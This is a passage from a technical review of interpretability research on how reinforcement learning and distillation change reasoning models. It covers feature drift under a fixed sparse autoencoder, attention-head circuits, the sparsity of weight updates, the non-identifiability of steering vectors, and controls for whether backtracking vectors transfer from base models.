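Most of the comparisons so far used a model only before and after training. Following a feature through the checkpoints saved during RL can also show when it changed and whether it was there at the start. The hard part is recognizing the same feature across checkpoints, because separately trained dictionaries divide up the activations differently.

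Shi and colleagues ran into this problem. They saved five checkpoints from each training run, trained a crosscoder for each one, and compared the 50 features most specific to the trained model. In the supervised run, many of the 50 stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next. In the RL run, almost none did until late in training, and the researchers concluded that RL explores different features before it settles. But they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. Few features were strongly specific to the RL-trained model, so its top 50 probably included many that were only weakly specific, and small errors could change which of these made the list.

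### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid the matching problem with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, the RL algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and kept 13 checkpoints from step 0 to step 600. They pooled activations from all 13 at layer 27 of 28 and trained a single sparse autoencoder on them, with 12,288 features of which 32 are active at a time. They then froze the autoencoder and applied it to every checkpoint, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout and only its strength can change.

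The drift of a feature f is the change in its average strength between the first checkpoint and the last:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0), \qquad \bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}$$

Here z is the strength of the feature on prompt i at checkpoint t. If a feature has strengths of 0, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts before RL and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 afterward, its average rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a drift of +0.4.

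A feature that RL created would start with an average activation of zero, but an old direction that became active on new prompts would look the same. Crosscoders have the same ambiguity. With a fixed dictionary, a direction that rotates can also look like one that weakens. If training turned a direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the original feature would register 80% of its former strength.

The choice of token is a bigger limitation for questions about backtracking. Du and colleagues trained the dictionary on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so a signal such as "this step looks wrong" is unlikely to be active there. They later applied the dictionary to generated text, but it could not have learned a direction that appears only in the middle of a solution. The dictionary also left 52–54% of the activation variance unexplained, so it could easily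 miss a new direction.

### Formatting features near the output

The features changed most in the late layers. Du and colleagues used separate dictionaries at five depths, and the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. They also report drifts of up to 0.81 for single features at layer 27 and don't explain the difference in scale, so the trend across layers is more informative than the size of the drifts. At layer 27, about ten features accounted for most of the change.

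Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual. The overlap between the active features and those of the starting model fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. For two sets of 32 features, that would mean they shared about 27. But Du and colleagues also report that about 86% of the total strengthening happened before step 50, within the first interval they could measure, since they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps.

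To interpret the features, the researchers looked at the generated tokens where each was most active. Features that RL strengthened responded to paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, the edges of mathematical notation, and arithmetic operators. Features that it weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text. Features whose strength rose in step with the reward showed the same pattern. The researchers therefore describe the change as mostly formatting. However, the feature that responds to arithmetic operators was among the most strengthened, and writing out more calculations could be a change in reasoning as well as in layout.

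The changes were partly reproducible. Across four RL algorithms, the drifts of all features had an average correlation of 0.42. Which features weakened was more consistent across runs than which features strengthened.

### How much of the gain is the answer tag

During training, a correct answer earned a reward only if the model put it in a box or between answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in a valid format; format-free accuracy, which accepts a correct answer in any format; and the share of responses with a valid format. They added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model at layer 27, at four strengths.

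| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-free accuracy | Valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but none of these results gives that figure. For strict accuracy at strength 10, steering recovers (19.2 − 5.0)/(17.5 − 5.0), or about 114%, of the gain. The scores are consistent with a 120-problem test on which, by the strict measure, the starting model got 6 right, the steered model 23 and the RL-trained model 21. A two-problem difference between the steered and RL-trained models is well within the noise, and strength 10 was the best of four settings.

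Most of this gain comes from more responses having a valid wrapper. Strict accuracy is roughly format-free accuracy multiplied by the share of responses with a valid wrapper. If steering had raised that share to 60% without changing format-free accuracy, strict accuracy would still have reached about 0.275 × 0.600 = 16.5%. In one example about DVDs, the starting model reached the correct answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tags. The RL-trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

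The RL-trained model solved only about 4 more problems out of 120 on the format-free measure, so steering had hardly any reasoning gain to recover. The experiment shows that a few directions near the output can make a model format its answers properly. This resembles the earlier finding that a last-layer vector worked largely by promoting a suitable opening word, and it provides little evidence about backtracking.

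A simpler comparison suggests that prompting can recover more of RL's gain on easier problems. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K before RL from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. The examples therefore recovered 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500.

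### Gains beyond formatting

The first run seemed to plateau because its learning rate had decayed. Du and colleagues continued training from there for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, and format-free accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% at the start. The 30.0% seems to be the score before any RL, because only 10.8% of those responses had a valid wrapper. If so, the gain covers both stages, though the first added little. The gain is 13 more correct answers on 120 problems, which is suggestive but close to what chance could produce. Longer training may therefore improve reasoning in ways that the first 600 steps did not.

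The researchers also looked for features that the model needs for arithmetic. They selected features that were active in the starting model's rare correct answers, responded more to hard mathematics than to trivial prompts, grew stronger with RL, and were prominent late in a response. Removing these features from the RL-trained model lowered its format-free accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features instead changed format-free accuracy by less than a point. Removing the arithmetic features lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2 points, so the damage was fairly specific to mathematics.

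Holding the arithmetic features at a chosen strength in the starting model added at most 6 points, compared with about 34 points from RL. During a response, the features stayed active in the RL-trained model but faded in the starting model, so RL seems to have changed how long the model keeps using an existing direction. However, features were selected only if they were active in the starting model's correct answers, so this method could not have found any that RL created. It would also help to know whether removing the features hurts the starting model's arithmetic as much as the RL-trained model's. If it does, they matter for arithmetic in general and reveal less about RL.

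Shi and colleagues got a more positive result from adding features. They collected questions that a base model got wrong and its RL-trained version got right on five tests of science and common sense. They then looked for features that were more active in the RL-trained model on all five tests, and found 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL-trained models miss 14–46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models made them answer 13–56% correctly.

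These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the base models had every selected question wrong and the RL-trained models had every one right. Any disturbance could therefore only raise the base models' scores and lower the RL-trained models' scores. Most of the questions have four options, so if steering merely moved a base model from its wrong answer to one of the other three at random, about a third of its answers would become correct. Qwen3-4B gained 33–38% on four of the five tests, which is close to that rate. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 56% on one test, which is harder to explain this way. Repeating the intervention with random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

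Du and colleagues also checked whether RL let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. The base model solved 23.5% of the problems with one sample, 60% with four, 91% with 16, and all 29 with 64.

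This agrees with the pass@k results for standard RL, but it is an easy test of the claim. The base model already answered these grade-school problems correctly about a quarter of the time, and the count includes right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Even with no exceptions among 29 problems, the true share of exceptions could be as high as about 10%.

A more direct test would train a model on a task whose features are known in advance and check whether RL adds a feature the model lacked. Du and colleagues announce such a synthetic benchmark in their abstract and introduction, but they don't describe its design or report a result in the main text or appendix. Their evidence therefore supports reuse in short training runs but leaves open whether RL can create a new direction.

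### New features from hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest claim for new features under RL. (RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can verify.) The researchers sorted training problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained separate copies on easy, medium and hard problems, where hard meant no correct attempts. To follow the features, they used a frozen temporal sparse autoencoder, a variant designed to find features that persist over neighboring tokens. They applied it to the reasoning itself at layer 16, which is closer to the middle of the network than the layer Du and colleagues' dictionary read.

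For each feature, they tracked a score of how strongly it was associated with a list of reasoning words:

$$\text{score}_f = \frac{\mu_f^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_f^{\,\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_f^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here μ⁺ is the feature's average strength on reasoning words, μ⁻ is its average strength on other words, and H measures how evenly it responds to different groups of reasoning words. A feature counted as emerging in one copy if its score rose markedly there and stayed flat, fell or rose much less in the other two. The researchers found 5 such features for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones, and describe the hard-problem features as qualitatively new.

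But this definition compares the three copies with each other, and a feature can qualify even if it was present at the start. The score measures a feature's share of the total, so it can rise even when the feature itself stays the same. For example, if a feature has an average strength of 2 on reasoning words and the total for all features falls from 100 to 50, its share doubles from 2% to 4%. Something like this could have happened here, because training on hard problems weakened many existing reasoning features. The dictionary also came from a model trained on all the problems, so it would probably miss a direction that arose only in the copy trained on hard ones.

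The features strengthened by training on hard problems don't look much like better reasoning. They include features for filler words, the letters that label points in geometry, and subscripts. The copy of the model trained on hard problems scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for the model trained on all the problems. Some of its rewards came from lucky answers. It got one geometry problem right by writing only a boxed 40, with no reasoning. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave better results and strengthened features for checking a proof and stating a conclusion. The study provides good evidence that the choice of problems affects which features RL strengthens, but weak evidence that RL creates new ones.

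### Attention heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked changes in attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct using supervised learning on reasoning traces and, separately, GRPO. Every 100 steps, they estimated which connections in the network mattered most for a set of competition problems. These connections form a circuit, and they counted a head as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

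Supervised training added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most lasted to the end. With GRPO, only a few heads appeared at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised training builds new pathways while GRPO mainly improves existing ones. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in features.

However, the term "emergent" overstates the change, because training adds no heads to the network. A head enters the circuit when the scores of its connections pass a threshold, so one that was slightly too weak to count before training could emerge after a small change. The circuits also depend on which openings the researchers compared. For the reasoning model, they contrasted openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with the way the starting model begins an answer, and for the starting model they reversed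 the roles. Some emergent heads may therefore have more to do with the style of an opening than with the reasoning that follows.

Removing the heads or changing their strength gave mixed results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, removing 5 to 10 emergent heads lowered accuracy on AMC problems from 66.2% to 59.0%, but removing heads found only in the starting model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing emergent heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. Strengthening the GRPO heads in the starting model raised its accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60%, but weakening them raised it to 63%.

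The contrast between supervised training and GRPO also depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern closer to supervised training. Park and colleagues suggest that a model that is weaker at mathematics has more to learn, so RL has to recruit more of the network. The learning rate may also contribute to the contrast, since it was 40 times as high for supervised training as for GRPO in the main Qwen experiments. Even for supervised training, the heads are better evidence of a change in how the model uses its existing structure than of new structure.

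### How many weights change

Weights can be compared directly, unlike features and heads, which are interpretations of what a network does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of ten published models before and after training with RL or related methods that learn from preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% stayed the same despite thousands of training steps. Supervised training left only 6–15% unchanged.

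The changes were spread over nearly all layers and were close to full rank, so no small set of directions could reproduce them exactly. Full RL therefore makes a different kind of change from a tiny adapter, even though the adapter can recover much of RL's gain. But tiny changes add to rank as much as large ones do, so a few directions could still produce most of the effect.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With one RL method, the retrained model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the fully trained model. Training the small subnetwork was therefore enough to match full training, but the researchers could identify it only after training the whole model once.

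These results seem to show that RL leaves most of a network alone. Later work suggests that much of the effect is rounding. Models usually run on numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain, a change to a weight w is visible in this format only if it is larger than about

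$$|\Delta w| \approx \frac{|w|}{256}$$

A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the change would take roughly 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change because most updates were too small to alter them in one step.

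Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changed weights again with a measure suited to BF16. The earlier count had treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change, which can miss real changes in very small weights. By this measure, RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, and supervised training left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. The lowest figures for RL, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of the ProRL model, which trained for unusually long on varied problems. When the team raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

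Rounding doesn't explain everything, because RL changed some parts of the network more consistently than others. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same distilled model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. RL's changes also tended to fall outside the weights that contribute most to the dominant directions of each weight matrix, while those from supervised training were concentrated there. The researchers attribute this to structure the network acquired during pretraining. This is consistent with RL reusing existing behavior directions, but a weight matrix can keep its dominant directions and still gain a new connection between a signal and a behavior.

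We can't tell from the number of changed weights whether reinforcement learning created new behavior directions or reused existing ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% of the weights changed, but that is about 94 billion weights, more than enough to create new directions.

The weights help explain why RL and distillation look so different. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training also left most weights unchanged (91% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B) when the model learned from its own correct answers. By contrast, a preference-based method changed more than 90% of the weights when its training text was unlike what the model would write. The amount of change therefore seems to depend more on how far the training text is from the model's own writing than on whether the method is RL. Distillation uses another model's text. Cai, Cao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why fixed vectors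 copied RL-trained teachers better than they copied other teachers.

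## What a successful or failed vector transfer can prove

Much of the case for reuse depends on one experiment, in which Ward and colleagues found a vector in base Llama-3.1-8B that made the distilled model backtrack but didn't make the base model do so. We can see directly what follows from a result like this in a model with only three numbers in its residual stream, whereas real networks are too complicated for that.

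### A residual stream with three entries

When a vector has no effect in a base model, the model may still represent what the vector stands for. Suppose the score of the word "Wait" is r · h, where h is the activation and r describes how later layers use it. Reasoning training changes r = (0, 0, 1) to r′ = (2, 0, 1). In both models, the first entry of h rises when a step looks wrong, so both have the direction v = (1, 0, 0) for "this step looks wrong". Adding 3v to h changes the score of "Wait" by r · 3v = 0 in the base model and by r′ · 3v = 6 in the trained one.

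Neither model's score depends on the direction u = (0, 1, 0). The vector v + √24 u has length √(1 + 24) = 5, so its cosine similarity to v is only 0.2. Yet adding three times this vector changes the trained model's score by 6, the same as adding 3v. Extracted vectors can easily include components like u, because the passages before a backtrack may also differ from other passages in topic or position.

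Finally, suppose researchers use optimization to find a vector that makes the base model write "Wait". The search will move along r, and adding 6r raises the score of "Wait" by 6. But if the third entry of h is zero on all text the base model reads or writes, the model never raises that score this way on its own.

| Vector added | Change in base model | Change in trained model | Cosine similarity to v |
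|---|---|---|---|
| 3v | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3(v + √24 u) | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 6r | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The toy model also shows why an extracted vector is better evidence than an optimized one. If v is a difference of means over base-model activations a(p), its effect in the trained model is

$$r' \cdot v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} r' \cdot a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} r' \cdot a(p)$$

The right-hand side is the average score that the trained model's later layers would give to the base model's activations before a backtrack, minus the average score they would give to its activations elsewhere. If the result is positive, the base model's activations already differ before a backtrack in a way that the trained model can use. A successful transfer from a base model supports this conclusion. The same conclusion doesn't follow for an optimized vector, which need not reflect any difference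 in the activations that a model produces. The equation is only approximate because real layers are not linear, and it is less accurate for the large multiples used in steering.

### The theorem on non-identifiability

The second row of the table is an example of a more general problem, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) try to prove and measure in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from its own multiples, has the same effect on the model's outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are never identifiable when researchers can read and change activations at only one layer.

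The argument begins by approximating the effect of steering on the scores o of all the words in the vocabulary:

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0, 0) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

Here x is the prompt, α is the steering strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J.

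The paper assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different values of the trait, and that J has a rank of at least 1, so steering can have some effect. None of these assumptions guarantees that a null space exists. J has tens of thousands of rows, one for each word, and only a few thousand columns, so it could have full rank. In that case, only the zero vector would satisfy Jv₀ = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is lower in practice, but a low effective rank only implies that some directions have a small effect, which is not quite the same as having no effect.

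The null space also depends on the prompt. Suppose J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another. Only the zero vector lies in both null spaces. The paper defines equivalent vectors as those that match on every prompt, but its proof treats J as the same for all prompts.

A simpler argument avoids both gaps for the studies of backtracking, which often reduce a model's behavior to one number, such as the average score or frequency of "Wait". To first order, adding a vector v changes the average score by w · v, where w is the average sensitivity of the score over all prompts. Vectors at right angles to w leave that average unchanged, and in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, they span 4,095 dimensions. A study that measures only how much a vector raises the average score of "Wait" therefore cannot identify the vector, whatever the rank of J.

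### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted a vector at the middle layer from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used classifiers to score the trait in the steered text. They then added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to the original and compared the results using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Researchers conventionally regard values below 0.2 as negligible.

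How much these additions changed the vector depends on its original length. If it was 5 units long, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles leaves a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, so a change in behavior would be surprising. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

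An appendix reports a stronger test, and its results count against the paper's conclusion. In this test, the added vector was as long as the original. Adding it moved the raw word scores 85–105% as far as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. The added vectors were therefore far from the null space, even if the classifiers detected little difference in the text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that replacing the original vector with a random one moved the scores further than adding a random one to it. But this would happen with or without a null space, because replacement also removes the original vector's effect. For formality in Llama, steering with the original vector moved the scores by 119, and adding the random vector moved them by 64. If the two effects are roughly at right angles, replacing one vector with the other should move the scores by √(119² + 64²)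 ≈ 135, which is close to the measured 137.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. In Llama, these activations varied along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. If they recorded one activation per prompt, as their definitions suggest, the activations couldn't have spanned more than 200 dimensions in any model. Changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can also have a strong effect. The reward-related vectors of Cai, Cao and colleagues lay mostly in such directions and still raised accuracy. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

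The paper also compares each original vector with one from a different method, which uses the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, but d stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, and d was 0.19. Both vectors may have changed sentiment in the same way, but d would also be small if neither had much effect.

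So the experiments are weak evidence for large sets of exactly equivalent vectors. Studies of reasoning models give better evidence that different vectors can produce the same behavior. In these models, researchers have found nearly orthogonal vectors that each control backtracking and orthogonal vectors that each raise accuracy.

### Which claims about reasoning survive

Steering can work even when the vectors are non-identifiable, and Venkatesh and Kurapath say explicitly that the vectors do shift behavior. Results about control therefore still hold. The base model's vector makes distilled Llama backtrack, and a trained vector recovers most of the gain from RL, whether or not other vectors would do the same.

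The contrast between the base and distilled Llama models also still holds, because Ward and colleagues added the same vector to both. Any component of that vector that has no effect on either model's behavior was present in both tests, so it can't explain the difference. In the toy model, the contrast is between r and r′, and vectors other than v might also reveal it.

Claims about what a vector *is* have weaker support. Ward and colleagues infer from a cosine similarity of 0.74 that the base and distilled vectors capture the same representation. But an unread component like u can lower the similarity of two vectors that have the same effect. If both vectors share such a component, it can also raise their similarity even though they differ in the components that affect behavior.

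Measuring more than one behavior narrows what a transfer result could mean. Cheng and colleagues could distinguish their two nearly perpendicular vectors because only one strongly changed the models' reported confidence. They also found that, in Olmo 3, the confidence vector directly promoted "flawless" and "perfected" in one direction and "questionable" in the other, whereas the vector computed from decisions to stop or reconsider directly promoted the start of the tag that ends the reasoning.

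### Forcing a behavior by an unused route

The third row of the toy table describes a different problem, in which a vector works by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in activation patching, where researchers copy part of an activation from one input to another. They combined two directions:

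$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, which doesn't affect the output, but not along the dormant direction, which could. For example, suppose the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0), and the output equals the second entry. Copying the whole activation doesn't change the output. Copying only the part along (0.71, 0.71) shifts the activation by (0.5, 0.5), so the output changes by 0.5 because of a difference that otherwise wouldn't affect it.

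In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition also covers explanations that seem perfectly good. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, where most reasoning vectors act, than inside the feed-forward layers.

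Later work shows that directions chosen by optimization can exaggerate effects in the residual stream too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned directions with copying the whole activation, a control that involves no learning, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the entire input. On a task about movie reviews, copying only a learned direction moved the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

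Part of an activation can have more effect than the whole because the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest has an effect of about −2. Training a direction to have a larger effect favors such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess effect disappeared.

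The same suspicion applies to vectors trained with RL, because they are also optimized for their effect. Their large gains show what the frozen layers can do when such a vector is added, but the network may never produce a similar vector itself. The comparison with Tanyel and Ayvaz isn't exact, because they copied parts of activations, whereas the reasoning studies add a constant vector. The vector from Ward and colleagues is less open to this suspicion because they computed it from recorded activations, though they chose where and how strongly to add it based on the effect.

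Even an unoptimized vector may need to be unnaturally large to work. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors built from average activations on two language tasks. Qwen had to change verbs from the present to the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between an activation with the task and one without it for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama. They produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of supplying the natural activations at every remaining layer. Adding the vectors at natural size and transplanting the natural activation at a single layer both had almost no effect. The team picked two settings where steering worked especially well, so these ratios may not be typical.

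Size-matched and random controls also matter because some models respond to a wider range of vectors than others. In the same study, Llama responded mainly to the vector for the task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. Controls of equal length would therefore make the positive results on reflection in base Qwen models more convincing.

Shih and colleagues also ran a test that gives stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the written text. If the state were a running total of 5 and the next move were "add 2", this would be like changing the 5 internally to an 8 and checking whether the model then writes 10. On two versions of the task, the model's next state followed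 from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. The model was evidently computing from the edited value, since an edit that merely favored one answer would have favored it regardless of the move.

A comparable test for backtracking would apply the vector at different steps of the same solution. If the vector represents "this step looks wrong", the model should go back to whichever step the researchers applied it to. If it only makes "Wait" more likely, the step the model reconsiders should depend much less on where they applied the vector.

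Telling the two cases apart is hard in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. The shift is harmless in directions that later layers ignore, but in other directions it can activate hidden pathways. The paper offers no general way to recognize the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up that problem and points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

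### Similarity that comes from shared weights

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model's activations will be similar to the base model's after almost any training. For example, in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference between sentences, grade-school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. For every task, the activations at the three layers examined had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those of the starting model.

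That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.74 between the two backtracking vectors, because whole activations share a large component that raises their similarity. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although their second entries are opposite. A difference of means subtracts the shared component, so one would expect lower values. Chopra also used far less training data, at most 2,000 examples per task compared with about 800,000 for DeepSeek.

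High overall similarity can hide changes too. When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model, feature similarity fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Features switch off below a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can change which ones are active. A backtracking mechanism could change substantially while the activations as a whole barely changed.

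The right control is to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on a similar amount of text unrelated to reasoning, run it on the same traces, and extract the backtracking vector in the same way. If this vector's similarity to the base vector is also about 0.74, the original similarity is not evidence of anything specific to reasoning. Researchers could also steer the control model with the base vector. If it starts to backtrack, training on reasoning traces was not needed to make the direction effective. No published study appears to have run this control for a backtracking vector.

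Shared weights do not guarantee that a vector will keep its effect. When Sinii and colleagues moved reward-trained vectors between related Qwen models, the vectors kept only about a third of their benefit on average. *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives a clearer example, from a model fine-tuned to detect when someone has steered it. A simple linear rule predicted how an injected vector would change the activations about equally well in the original and fine-tuned models, with cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.83 to the actual changes. But adding the change predicted for the original model did not make the fine-tuned model report steering, while adding the one predicted for the fine-tuned model did. Training had apparently redirected an existing pathway toward a new output.

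In distilled Llama, by contrast, the base model's vector worked. It could have failed, so its success is some evidence that distillation reused this particular direction.

### Activations recorded on someone else's text

A base model that reads a reasoning model's traces is processing text that it would rarely write. This changes its activations in a systematic way. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures the change by averaging a model's activations on a reference answer, which may come from a stronger teacher, and subtracting the average on the model's own answer to the same prompt:

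$$v = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) - h_{\text{pred}}(x_i)\right]$$

Borrowed text can distort a backtracking vector if it shifts activations before backtracks differently from activations elsewhere. An equal shift would cancel in the difference of means. Suppose the means are (4, 2) before backtracks and (2, 2) elsewhere, so the vector is (2, 0). If borrowed text adds (0, 5) to both means, the vector doesn't change. But the passages that lead up to a "Wait" may be especially unlike what the base model would write. If borrowed text adds (0, 8) there and (0, 5) elsewhere, the vector becomes (2, 3), and its larger component reflects unfamiliar text.

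The vector from base Llama could therefore partly represent the kind of writer who is about to change course. Such a signal would help a model predict other people's text, and the distilled model could have learned to use it when writing in that style. This would still count as reuse, but the direction would represent a style of writing more than an error in the reasoning.

To test this, researchers could extract the vector from text that the base model wrote itself. This would take many samples, because base models rarely backtrack. Zhu and colleagues found reflective words in only 0.6% of the responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, so collecting 300 such responses would take about 50,000 attempts, which is feasible for a small model. If the resulting vector also makes the distilled model backtrack, borrowed text does not explain the effect. Neither Ward and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran this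 test.

### Why a vector may seem to do nothing

A failed transfer has more possible explanations than a successful one. For instance, the vector may have been applied at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B toward Paris while it completed the sentence "Big Ben is located in". At layer 22 the model continued with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 but not at the middle layer, layer 8. Anyone who had tried only the usual middle layer would have concluded that neither model could be steered this way.

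Ward and colleagues report a sweep of all 32 layers only for the distilled model. The null result in base Llama would be much stronger if it held across a full sweep of layers and strengths. Success in the last few layers would still need careful interpretation, because a vector there can directly raise the score of "Wait" and make even a model with no backtracking mechanism write the word.

A transfer may also fail because the vector is poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the individual differences used to compute a vector point in inconsistent directions. A poor vector is unlikely to explain the failure in base Llama, because the same vector worked in the distilled model. Reflection may instead be hard to induce. Chang and colleagues found it easier to suppress than to induce, but suppression can hardly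 be measured in a model that almost never backtracks.

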